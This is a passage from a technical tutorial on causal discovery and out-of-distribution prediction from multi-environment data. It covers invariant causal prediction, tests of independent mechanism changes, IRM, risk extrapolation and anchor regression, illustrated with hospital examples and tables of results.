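More data makes it easier to reject unstable sets. But because the test checks for identical relations, with enough data it also rejects useful sets, whose relations differ too little between environments to matter for prediction. Suppose the effect of exposure on severity is 1 in one hospital and 1.01 in the other, with s² = 1 and s² = 4. With 100,000 patients in each, a 5% test would reject {X1} about 80% of the time, and ICP would then probably reject every set and return nothing. Yet using a slope of 1 where the true slope is 1.01 raises the error only from 1 to 1.0004.

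Imperfect estimation has the same effect. In simulations by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, ICP found fewer true causes of one target when the sample size rose from 2,000 to 5,000. They attribute this to a slight bias in the fitted curves, which was enough in the larger samples to make the tests reject the true set.

Larger samples also don't help with mechanisms that have not yet changed. In the example of the ten hospitals with the same type of machine, ICP would return only X1, which would still be a safe predictor in the eleventh. But ICP's output is not always an invariant set. In the fertility study, it was the empty set, which the test had rejected because fertility rates differ between continents. To predict, one has to go back to the accepted sets.

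Heinze-Deml and colleagues tested their predictions by leaving out one continent at a time. For each country in the missing continent, they predicted the change in fertility between 1973 and 2008, combining the intervals from all the accepted sets of predictors. These intervals were designed to contain the true change at least 80% of the time, and did so in 88% of countries. Intervals from a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that used all nine predictors, contained it in only 61%. The random forest's intervals were typically much narrower, so part of the improvement comes from allowing for more uncertainty about which variables matter. The test covers only the kinds of difference that existed between continents during those 35 years. A policy or technology that later changed how child mortality affects family size could make all the accepted sets fail.

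## Testing whether mechanisms change independently

An invariance test compares a single conditional distribution across environments. Testing the principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM) is harder because, without knowing the causal graph, we don't know which conditional distributions are mechanisms. Any test therefore has to start from a proposed graph, factor the joint distribution according to that graph, and check whether the factors behave as independent mechanisms would. If they don't, the principle may be false, the graph may be wrong, or there may be a hidden confounder.

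Testing whether mechanisms are independent also requires them to vary. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, write that when each mechanism is fixed, independence is "very difficult, if not impossible, to test". With several environments, one can at least check whether the mechanisms change independently. Independent change is only one consequence of the principle of independent mechanisms, and mechanisms that never change pass this check automatically, even if they share information.

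When a joint distribution is factored in the wrong causal direction, changing one factor alone usually requires several mechanisms to change in matching ways. In an example from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), an older child may choose higher start positions without altering how speed depends on position. But changing the distribution of speeds while keeping the distribution of positions given speed fixed would require matching changes to the child's behaviour and the device that measures speed.

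### Counting changed mechanisms

If only a few mechanisms change between environments, the true graph should explain the differences with fewer changes than other graphs do. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, by Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, uses this idea to choose among Markov equivalent graphs. For each graph, the Mechanism Shift Score counts the variables whose distribution given their parents differs between two environments, and adds up these counts over all pairs of environments. The method picks the graph with the lowest score.

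A simple example has only X1 and Y, in three hospitals with s² = 1, 4 and 9. With X1 as the cause, the distribution of X1 differs in all three pairs of hospitals and the distribution of Y given X1 differs in none, so the score is 3. With Y as the cause, the variance of Y is 2, 5 and 10, and the slope of X1 on Y is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The distribution of Y and the distribution of X1 given Y therefore both differ in every pair, so the score is 6. If the slope of Y on X1 also differs between all three hospitals, both directions score 6 and the method cannot distinguish them.

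Suppose instead that this slope is 1 in the first two hospitals and 2 in the third. Checking only whether each factor ever changes would show that they all do, whichever variable is treated as the cause. But the first two hospitals still differ only in exposure, so the scores are 5 and 6, and the method identifies the right direction.

Perry and colleagues prove that no graph scores lower than the true one if the data are faithful, meaning here that a change in a variable's mechanism also changes its distribution given any other set of variables. Coordinated changes can violate this condition. Suppose s² rises from 1 to 1.5 while the variance of N falls from 1 to 0.5, so the variance of Y stays at 2. With X1 as the cause, both factors change, but with Y as the cause, only the distribution of X1 given Y changes, so the method picks the wrong direction. Like the earlier cancellation between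 s² and t², this would be an implausible coincidence if the mechanisms were independent.

The true graph may still tie with others. A pair of environments can break a tie if one variable's mechanism stays the same while a neighbouring variable's mechanism changes. If each mechanism differs between any two environments with probability ρ, independently of the others, this happens with probability at least ρ(1 − ρ). An even number n of environments forms n/2 separate pairs. For a class of m equivalent graphs, the probability that the true graph alone has the lowest score is therefore at least

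1 − m(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^(n/2).

For the three equivalent graphs of the running example and ρ = 0.5, this guarantees a 95% chance of success with 30 environments. If ρ is 0.1 or 0.9, the same guarantee requires 88. These are worst-case figures, so fewer environments may be enough in practice.

In simulations with six variables, Perry and colleagues found that the score worked best with a kernel test, which can detect nonlinear relations, and noticeably worse with a test designed for linear ones. As they added environments, the pairwise score eventually recovered the whole graph, but a method that pools all the environments identified only the equivalence class, because every mechanism had changed in at least one of them.

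They then applied the score to measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells under nine experimental conditions. One graph had the lowest score, and most of its arrows agreed with the network that biologists accept. The exceptions were arrows whose direction is ambiguous in the literature, some of which are probably part of feedback loops. This result is encouraging, but the method started from the equivalence class of the accepted network, so it was given which proteins are linked and only had to find the directions of the arrows.

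The score also depends on sample size. Perry and colleagues note that the method can work even if every mechanism changes, as long as only a few changes are large enough to detect. So, as with ICP, more data can make the method worse, because a large enough sample may reveal tiny changes in every pair of hospitals, and the two directions would then tie.

*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (Garg, Stettler and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by ruling out changes too small to matter. Its model finds hidden variables behind survey answers from different countries, but it assumes independent mechanisms and sparse changes, so the results cannot test either assumption.

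### Testing whether changes are related

Counting how many mechanisms change ignores how they change. In *Multi-domain Causal Structure Learning in Linear Systems*, Ghassami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2018) treat the values of a parameter in different environments as a sample. They then test whether the variance of the proposed cause is independent of the slope and residual variance of the proposed effect.

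Suppose four hospitals combine two values of s² with two slopes of Y on X1, and the variance of N is always 1:

| s² | Slope of Y on X1 | Variance of Y | Slope of X1 on Y | Variance of X1 given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3 | 37 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The slope of Y on X1 is equally likely to be 1 or 3 whatever the value of s², so knowing s² does not help predict it. But the variance of X1 given Y is about 0.1 in the two hospitals where severity varies most and at least 0.5 in the other two. This dependence between the variance of severity and the variance of X1 given Y counts against Y as the cause.

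Counting would also pick X1 here, with a count of 8 against 12, because some hospitals share a mechanism. If every s² and every slope differed slightly, the count would be 12 for both directions. A test for dependence could still find the right direction, given enough hospitals.

General tests of independence need a lot of data, and here each environment is only one data point. Ghassami and colleagues therefore propose a simpler test that assumes the equations are linear. They average the logarithms of the slope and the residual variance over the environments where the proposed cause varies most, and compare these averages with those from the environments where it varies least. In the table, the averages are the same for s² = 1 and s² = 4. In the reverse direction, the variance of Y is 2 in the hospital where Y varies least and 37 in the one where it varies most, and the variance of X1 given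 Y falls from 0.50 in the first to 0.11 in the second.

*Multi-domain Causal Structure Learning in Linear Systems* (2018) reports that its methods can generally find the causal direction from fewer than ten environments, or from two if part of the system stays the same. With few environments, the shortcut did much better than a general test of independence. One NeurIPS reviewer objected in a published review that the method still seemed to need more samples and environments than real applications may offer.

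Huang and colleagues do not assume linear equations. They first test which mechanisms change by treating the environment as an extra variable. If only one of two linked variables has a changing mechanism, invariance can be enough to determine which one causes the other. They regard this as a special case of independent change, since a constant is independent of anything. They see no general reason why only one mechanism should change.

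When the distribution of the proposed cause and the distribution of the effect given the cause both change, the method measures how similar the environments are to one another in each distribution. If environments that are similar in one also tend to be similar in the other, the two distributions are dependent. The method computes this dependence for both causal directions and chooses the direction with less dependence.

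This rule chooses a direction even if the mechanisms are dependent in both directions, so by itself it uses the ICM principle without testing it. A second version leaves the direction undetermined if the dependence exceeds a threshold in both directions.

### Comparing patients from the same hospital

Guo and colleagues' causal de Finetti theorem links independent mechanisms to independences between individual cases from the same environment. One can test these independences directly, without estimating the mechanisms.

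If exposure causes illness, one patient's illness is independent of the exposure of another patient from the same hospital once we know the first patient's own exposure. If illness causes exposure, the same holds with the two variables swapped.

Guo and colleagues simulated between 100 and 4,000 environments with two yes-or-no variables and drew only two cases from each. They tested both independences, along with a third that would hold if the variables were unrelated, and chose the hypothesis with the highest p-value. With enough environments, this method chose correctly every time.

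For larger graphs, the algorithm first looks for variables that have no effects, such as the laboratory reading X2 in the running example. Given the first patient's exposure and severity, that patient's reading is independent of the second patient's exposure and severity. The algorithm sets X2 aside and repeats the search among the remaining variables until all the variables are in causal order. It then tests which variables are directly linked.

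The identification result assumes that every mechanism varies between environments. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for two variables, the causal direction is identifiable under faithfulness if either the distribution of the cause or the mechanism of the effect varies. Hospitals that differ only in their exposure rates meet this weaker condition.

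### What a failed test can mean

If the factors are dependent in both directions, Huang and colleagues infer a common cause that is constant within each environment, such as economic policy in data on stock prices. Ghassami and colleagues support this kind of inference by arguing that if the parameters of two mechanisms change together, some causal path must connect them, which contradicts the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. But if every dependence counts as evidence of a confounder, no data could count against the principle that mechanisms change independently.

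For prediction, it matters whether the common cause affects every patient in a hospital equally, as a budget cut might, or varies from patient to patient, like the unmeasured habit in the earlier example. With the habit, the slope of Y on X1 is 1 + 1/v, where v = 1 + s² is the variance of exposure. Anyone who knows v can therefore calculate the slope, even if only the mechanism for exposure differs between hospitals.

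In *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments*, Karlsson and Krijthe use dependences like this to look for confounders. Assuming independent mechanisms, they derive conditional independences that fail only if there is hidden confounding. In simulations and in tests on partly real data, their procedure was usually right about whether there was a confounder, particularly when the confounding was strong. They also examine what happens when their assumptions fail, including that of independent mechanisms.

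That assumption carries a lot of weight, because coordinated mechanisms can produce exactly the same data without a confounder. Suppose there is no habit, and

Y = (1 + 1/v)X1 + noise of variance 2 − 1/v,

perhaps because hospitals with more varied exposure treat their patients differently. In every hospital, the joint distribution of X1 and Y is the same as with the habit. Ni makes the general point that a larger sample cannot separate explanations that imply the same distribution.

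The two explanations lead to different decisions. In a hospital with s² = 1, where the slope is 1.5, lowering everyone's exposure by one unit would lower average severity by 1 if the habit explains the pattern, and by 1.5 if coordinated mechanisms do. An experiment on exposure would show which explanation is right, and measuring the habit might too.

Biased selection of patients can also make factors change together. In the earlier example, clinics admit only patients above some level of severity. If that level differs between clinics, the distribution of exposure among admitted patients will also differ, and so will the relation between exposure and severity. The relation between severity and the laboratory reading will stay the same.

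*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) uses such patterns to distinguish selection from confounding. When the selection rule changes, the observed factors change for every direct or indirect cause of selection. When the distribution of a confounder changes, they change only for the variables that the confounder directly affects. Given a causal graph, the algorithm looks for groups of variables whose factors change between the same environments. For each group, it divides the number of variables in the group by the number in the set containing the group and all its causes. If the result is at least 60%, the algorithm reports selection. Otherwise, it reports confounding.

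This rule would fail in the example with the habit. If the habit varies more in some hospitals than in others, the factors for X1 and Y change together. X1 is the only observed cause of Y, so the share is 100%, and the algorithm would report selection. Nanavati and colleagues acknowledge that confounders can produce such patterns, but they prefer selection because it explains them with fewer arrows.

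They tested the algorithm on the same protein data by creating confounding and selection artificially. When they removed the protein PKC from the data, making it a hidden confounder, the algorithm correctly reported confounding. When they kept only the fifth of the samples with the most PKC and then removed PKC, the algorithm reported selection and found six of PKC's eight direct and indirect causes.

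In the unaltered data, the algorithm found related changes in three pairs of proteins, which Nanavati and colleagues attribute to known interactions and shared regulation. The experimental treatments may instead have acted on several mechanisms at once. The algorithm's results don't show which explanation is correct, because it assumes that the underlying mechanisms change independently and that each differs in fewer than half of the pairs of environments.

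### How many environments the tests need

The table shows how much data some of these tests used. It also includes the invariance test that had an 80% chance of rejecting {X2} in the running example. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

| Test | Environments | Cases in each |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance of {X2} | 2 | about 280 |
| Mechanism Shift Score, six variables | 3 | 500 |
| Related changes, two linear variables | fewer than 10 | 1,000 |
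| Causal de Finetti, two variables | 100 to 4,000 | 2 |
| Causal de Finetti, three variables | 10,000 | 2 |
| Causal de Finetti, four variables | 100,000 | 2 |

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs a very large number of environments, and suggest looking for an algorithm that needs fewer environments when each has more cases. Few applications have data from 10,000 hospitals, but many have data from thousands of patients per hospital. Nanavati and colleagues used between 6 and 26 environments in their simulations, twice the number of variables.

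An invariance test can reject a set of predictors after comparing two hospitals, and more patients in each hospital make it more powerful. A test of whether two mechanisms change independently needs many hospitals, because each hospital supplies only one value for each mechanism. Even if we knew s² and the slope of Y on X1 exactly in ten hospitals, their correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. We would need about 29 hospitals to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Passing such a test with nine or ten environments is therefore weak evidence that the mechanisms are independent. Choosing the better of two directions is easier, which helps explain why Ghassami and colleagues could do so with so few environments.

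Some datasets do contain many environments. Ghassami and colleagues, for example, treated each of 84 successive days of recordings from one person's brain as an environment. But successive days or years may not be independent draws. If exposure became steadily more varied over 20 years while treatment steadily improved for unrelated reasons, s² and the slope would be strongly correlated across the years. Someone who tested the years as 20 independent environments would wrongly conclude that the mechanisms depend on each other, because both changed steadily over time.

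## Training for stability with a penalty instead of a test

Invariant causal prediction tests every set of predictors, which is impossible with thousands of them. Even an image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ sets of pixels. Testing them would also be pointless, because a cow can stand anywhere in the picture, so no set of pixels corresponds to it. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causal relations hold between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels. A method for images therefore has to build its own features, as a neural network does when it is trained to reduce a loss. Since 2019, researchers have tried adding a penalty for instability to that loss.

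### Two penalties

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features of the predictors, and a rule that turns them into predictions, with the lowest total loss over the training environments. The constraint is that the rule must be the best one for those features in every environment. Checking this exactly means solving one optimisation problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation in practice. They minimise

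Σ R_e(Φ) + λ Σ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²,

where Φ is the prediction, R_e is its average loss in environment e, and λ is the weight on stability. The derivative is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in that environment. Ahuja and colleagues later avoided the nested problem in another way, by searching for the equilibrium of a game between the environments.

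Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise differences in the loss itself. The simpler of their two methods, V-REx, minimises

Σ R_e + β Var(R_1, …, R_m).

The name comes from the other version, which minimises the largest weighted average of the losses, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. If a rule has losses of 0.2 and 0.3 in two hospitals, weights of −1 and 2 give 0.4, the loss to expect if the difference between the hospitals continued one step further. If the losses are equal, the weighted average is the same whatever the weights.

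The two methods enforce different kinds of invariance. With squared loss, exact IRM requires the mean of Y given the features to be the same everywhere, while risk extrapolation requires only the average loss to be the same. Neither requires the whole conditional distribution to be the same. In the running example, one can work out which linear rule each method chooses when its penalty is very strong:

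| Two hospitals | IRM | Risk extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| s² = 1 and 4, t² = 0.25 and 1 | X1 | X1 |
| s² = 1 and 3, t² = 0.25 and 0.5 | (8/9) X2 | X1 |
| Variance of N = 1 and 2, s² = t² = 1 in both | X1 | X2 |

In the second row, the mean of Y given X2 happens to be the same in both hospitals. IRM selects X2 over X1 because X2 has errors of 0.22 and 0.44, while X1 has an error of 1. On a new machine with t² = 4 and s² = 1, the error of X2 would be 3.19. Risk extrapolation avoids this mistake because the two errors of X2 differ. In the third row, the disease itself is less predictable in one hospital, so X1 has errors of 1 and 2. X2 has an error of 1 in both hospitals, so risk extrapolation selects it, although X2 depends entirely on the machine.

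Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report that their method did poorly in simulations where the noise in Y differed between environments. They prove that equal losses identify the causal rule in linear models if there are three different hard interventions on each predictor. Their more general theorem requires equal losses under every possible intervention on the predictors and assumes that Y is equally predictable at all values of its causes.

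### The coloured digits

The best-known test of these methods is an artificial task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A classifier must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Shape determines the label (with noise) and the label determines the colour, so the task follows the chain X1 → Y → X2, with the shape in the image as X1 and its colour as X2.

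| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Minimising the worst training loss | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Minimising the worst loss across the training environments hardly helps, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both. IRM and V-REx lose accuracy in training and make little use of colour.

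These results depend on information that would not be available in practice. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. According to *Fishr* (2021), the best of 50 random trials used a penalty weight λ of about 91,000. Krueger and colleagues reused the same settings for V-REx. On a benchmark version of the task, with settings chosen from the training environments alone, they report about 52% accuracy for ERM, IRM and V-REx. The experiment shows that the penalties can make a network ignore an unstable feature, but not that anyone could find the right settings without knowing how the colours will change.

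Krueger and colleagues also varied how common certain digits or shades were across the training environments. When these differences were large, IRM never beat chance in 340 random settings, while V-REx beat chance in 2% to 24% of them, depending on the type of difference.

### Turning the target into noise

Müller and colleagues aim for the full invariance assumption. They consider features h(X) for which Y is independent of the environment given h(X). Among these, they look for the features that carry as much information about Y as possible in the environment where they carry the least. One can't easily test the independence constraint for every function a network might compute, so they replace it with a condition on noise.

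The method uses a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns Y into a noise variable R, given the features. In the simplest case, Y = X1 + N and the feature is X1. The flow subtracts X1 from Y to get R = N, and adding X1 back recovers Y. A flow can also represent noise whose size or shape depends on the features.

Müller and colleagues prove that if R is independent of the features and the environment together, then Y is independent of the environment given the features. Once the features are known, Y is a fixed function of R, and R has the same distribution in every environment, so Y does too. The method therefore minimises

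max over e of L_e(T, h) + λ D(R; h(X), E).

L_e measures how badly the flow T fits the distribution of Y in environment e. Improving the fit also makes the features more informative. D is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence that is zero only if R is independent of the features and the environment E. Both terms are differentiable, so ordinary gradient-based training can reduce them.

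This penalty would reject the rule (8/9) X2 that IRM selected in the earlier table, because the variance of Y − (8/9) X2 doubles from one hospital to the other. It would also reject X2 in the third row, because Y − X2 is correlated with X2. But it would reject X1 there as well, because the distribution of N differs between the hospitals. IRM allows such differences, so the stricter condition isn't always an advantage.

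Müller and colleagues compared several versions of the method in simulations with six variables. The table gives the median squared error in the unseen environment, with the 95th percentile in brackets. In the last column, the size of the noise depends on the parents of Y.

| Method | Linear | Piecewise linear | Noise depends on parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 1.08 (1.61) | 1.14 (1.54) | 1.35 (4.07) |
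| Flow that selects variables | 1.05 (4.2) | 1.08 (5.7) | 1.55 (8.64) |
| Invariant causal prediction | 0.99 (25.7) | 4.37 (23.49) | 8.94 (33.49) |
| ERM | 1.79 (3.84) | 2.01 (3.62) | 2.08 (5.86) |
| True parents | 1.06 (1.89) | 1.07 (2.15) | 1.37 (5.1) |

The plain flow did about as well as a network that was given the true parents, and its worst results were better. The version that selects individual variables had low median errors with linear and piecewise linear equations, but its 95th percentile was higher than ERM's in all three columns. Selecting variables helps to find causes, but a wrong selection can make predictions much worse. No intervention affected Y in these simulations, so the simulations test whether the method can find an invariant relation when one exists, not whether one is likely to exist.

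On the coloured digits, the method reached 68.5% accuracy in the test environment, similar to V-REx. Müller and colleagues had to add another term comparing R directly between the two training environments, because 90% and 80% are so close that the dependence measure alone gave too weak a signal. They report good results for a wide range of λ, but accuracy collapses in all environments if λ is too large.

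They describe their objective as derived from the principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM), but the algorithm enforces only invariance. The principle is used only to support the assumption that the mechanism of Y stays the same, and no training step checks whether the mechanisms are independent.

### How many environments IRM needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with a yes-or-no label and two groups of features. One group has the same relation to the label in every environment, while the other contains d features whose relation to it differs between environments. The method receives only a mixture of all these features, but it has unlimited data.

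They prove that if the mixture is linear and there are more than d training environments, IRM finds the best stable predictor, apart from exceptional cases. With d or fewer environments, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss, so IRM selects it instead.

For example, suppose two laboratory readings each have noise of variance 1. In hospital A, the readings of sick patients average 2 and 1, and in hospital B they average 1 and 2. Healthy patients have the same averages with a minus sign. Neither reading is stable, but their sum averages 3 for sick patients and −3 for healthy ones in both hospitals, so the best rule based on the sum is the same in both. In a third hospital with averages of 1 and 1, the sum would average 2 and −2, showing that it isn't stable either. With a hundred such readings, a hundred hospitals might not be enough, because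 one can choose a hundred weights to satisfy a hundred equations. The coloured digits are an unusually favourable case, with two environments and only one unstable feature.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a similar sufficient condition for linear models, but called it pessimistic because the number of environments it requires grows with the number of parameters. They hoped that far fewer would often be enough, and Kamath and colleagues prove that this can happen. If there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and their probabilities depend smoothly enough on some parameters, then almost any two environments are enough to identify all the features that satisfy exact IRM across the whole family. This is because there are only finitely many ways to group inputs into features, so it is unlikely that a feature satisfies exact IRM in both environments but not across the family.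 With continuous inputs, one can adjust a feature's weights until this happens.

For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features for inputs close to those seen in training, and all features for the rest. Few training inputs fall outside this range, so IRM's practical penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as d grows. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, almost every input falls outside it, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the relation between the unstable features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 90% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend their results to risk extrapolation and similar methods.

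The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and nearly satisfies the objective, so a low penalty in the training environments does not guarantee stability elsewhere. It does not show that training a real network would find this predictor.

### Why the practical penalty can accept an unstable predictor

IRM's practical penalty measures only whether rescaling all the predictions together would reduce the loss, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, and adding more environments does not fix this.

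Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this by reducing the coloured digits to two binary features. Shape matches the label in 90% of cases, and colour matches it in 80% of cases in one training environment and 75% in the other. The label is 1 or −1. Consider the cases where the shape indicates 1:

| Colour | Practical IRM predicts | True average, first environment | True average, second environment |
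|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with shape | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Disagrees with shape | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The predictions are too high in the first row and too low in the second, so shifting them all up or down would improve one row and worsen the other. These two effects balance exactly in both environments, so the penalty is zero even though the predictions depend on colour and the true averages differ between environments.

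When colour matches the label in 10% of cases, this predictor has a loss (half the mean squared error) of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for exact IRM, so the practical version relies on colour more than ERM does. It would still select this predictor if any number of training environments were added, provided colour matched the label more than 72% of the time in each.

With real images and networks, IRM did about as well as ERM instead of worse, but it lost the clear advantage it had on the original task. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned in 2019 that their penalty might be zero for some predictors that are not invariant, and they left open whether the rest of the objective would always exclude them.

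With limited data, the constraint can instead be too strict. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the practical constraint selects shape, and changed the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might. The only predictor that then satisfied the constraint exactly always predicted zero. So λ has to be large enough to discourage unstable features but small enough to allow for sampling noise, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

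### Anchor regression

Anchor regression asks for less than invariance. To protect against shifts of limited size, it gives extra weight γ to the part of the error that the environment, or "anchor", explains. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, illustrate it with a hidden confounder. In hospital terms, an unmeasured habit H raises both exposure and severity, and average exposure is 1 in half of the hospitals and −1 in the rest:

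- X = A + H + noise, where A is 1 or −1
- Y = X + 2H + noise

H and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but ordinary least squares gives a coefficient of 1.67, because high exposure is partly a sign of the habit. The anchor coefficient is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which falls from the least-squares value at γ = 1 towards the causal effect as γ grows. The table gives the errors in a new hospital, depending on its average exposure:

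| Average exposure | Least squares (1.67) | Anchor, γ = 5 (1.29) | Causal effect (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5 |

The anchor rule is the best of the three when average exposure is between about 1.5 and 3.5. With γ = 5, it has the smallest possible worst-case error for averages up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal rule is the safest for very large shifts, but for small ones it has a much higher error than least squares. Anchor regression is easy to compute because it is least squares on transformed data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow the anchor to affect Y or the hidden variables directly, so their guarantee does not require the parents of Y to be an invariant set.

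But the guarantee covers only the directions in which the anchor shifts the training data. In the running example, every variable has a mean of zero in every hospital, and only the variances differ between hospitals. Any linear rule then has the same average signed error in every hospital, so the penalty is always zero. Anchor regression would give the same rule as ERM for any γ, however much the machines differ.

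### Recent work

Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses the basic IRM objective. For example, *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) applies it to editing models that process both text and images. Other work changes the constraint. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) directly enforces conditional independence between the features that environments share and a variable that carries information about the environment. This is closer to Müller and colleagues' approach than to IRM. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) studies the requirement that a single way of encoding the data be optimal in every training environment.

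Researchers also study where the environments should come from. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) looks for an alternative to IRM for network-structured data, partly because such data often lack well-defined environments and guessing them by clustering may produce the wrong ones. Other researchers construct environments deliberately. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) creates training sets for text classification that differ in the strength of a misleading shortcut. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, build groups of problems with the same logical structure to train a model to reason the same way within each group.

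Constructed environments can fix the problem of the ten hospitals with identical machines, because a designer who suspects the machine can vary it on purpose. But they do not help with a shortcut nobody suspects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an unstable feature can still look invariant if the environments do not vary the right factors. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) renews the case for invariance as a route to causal knowledge, but it too defines success relative to a set of "admissible" changes, which someone has to specify.

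## When the target's relation to its causes is not invariant

Both the tests and the penalties are meant to find a relation to the target that stays the same in every environment. If any of the premises behind that relation fails, it may not exist. The pattern in the data and the analyst's options then depend on which premise failed.

### Changes to the target's own mechanism

Suppose doctors diagnose a disease when severity, which is X1 plus noise of variance 1, exceeds 1. A new guideline then lowers the threshold to 0.5. Among patients with X1 = 0, the share who get a diagnosis rises from 16% to 31%, although exposure affects the body as before. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) mention a real case in which states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the same household might receive them in one state but not in another.

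If one of ten hospitals adopts the new threshold, the distribution of the diagnosis given any set of predictors changes there. With enough data, invariant causal prediction (ICP) then rejects every set and returns nothing. Peters and colleagues suggest a repair for cases where at most a few environments, V, have such an intervention and nobody knows which. ICP then accepts a set of predictors if it passes the test in some group that leaves out at most V environments. The true causes still pass with the intended probability, because one of these groups leaves out all the affected hospitals. For each set of predictors, there are ten groups of nine to test with ten hospitals and V = 1, and 1,140 groups of 17 with 20 hospitals and V = 3.

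The repair also makes it easier for other sets to pass. If nine hospitals have the same laboratory machine and the tenth has a worse one, {X1, X2} passes once the test leaves out the tenth. The repair finds causes but doesn't provide a prediction for the hospital with the new guideline. If the records include severity, predicting severity and then applying whichever threshold the hospital uses is simpler.

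Unlabelled data can sometimes help. Let Y be severity again, and suppose a treatment has changed the slope of Y on X1 to β. The best rule is then 0.2 β X1 + 0.8 X2, as in the earlier example of relearning one mechanism. Since βX1 is also the average reading X2 among patients with the same exposure X1, the best rule gives a weight of 0.2 to this average and 0.8 to the patient's own reading, whatever the value of β. The hospital can obtain both without knowing anyone's severity. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (2022) studies such relations under the name "invariant matching property". They do not hold after every change to Y. If the variance of N rises from 1 to 4, the best weight on X2 rises from 0.8 to 0.94.

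Interventions on Y can even help find its causes. *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable* (2023) considers environments that differ only in the mechanism of Y. In the running example, the distribution of X2 would then differ between hospitals while that of X1 would not, so X2 must be an effect of Y.

### Hidden confounders

In the earlier example of an unmeasured habit H, X1 = H + noise and Y = X1 + H + N, where N has variance 1, so the causal effect of X1 on Y is always 1. But if H has variance h and the noise in X1 has variance u, the regression slope is

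1 + h/(h + u).

The table starts from h = u = 1 and changes one of them at a time.

| | Original | u rises to 4 | h rises to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of Y on X1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Error of the best rule using X1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Error of the old rule, 1.5 X1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Error of the causal rule, X1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Error of the rule 2 X1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The slope and the variance of Y move in both cases, so ICP returns nothing.

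When only u changes, Y − X1 = H + N keeps the same distribution. The hospital then works like an instrument, a variable that affects exposure, is independent of the habit, and affects severity only through exposure. Two-stage least squares, the usual method for instruments, predicts exposure from the instrument and then regresses Y on the predicted exposure. This requires the instrument to change the average exposure, but that average is zero in all of these hospitals. Peters and colleagues prove that a change in variance can be enough for their variant of ICP, which looks for a coefficient γ that gives Y − γX1 the same distribution everywhere.

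Searching over all values of γ becomes very slow with many predictors. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) uses a weaker condition, which requires only that the average product of X1 and Y − γX1 is the same in every environment. In the example, the average of X1·Y rises from 3 to 6 and the average of X1² rises from 2 to 5. Both rise by 3, so the condition gives γ = 3/3 = 1, the true effect.

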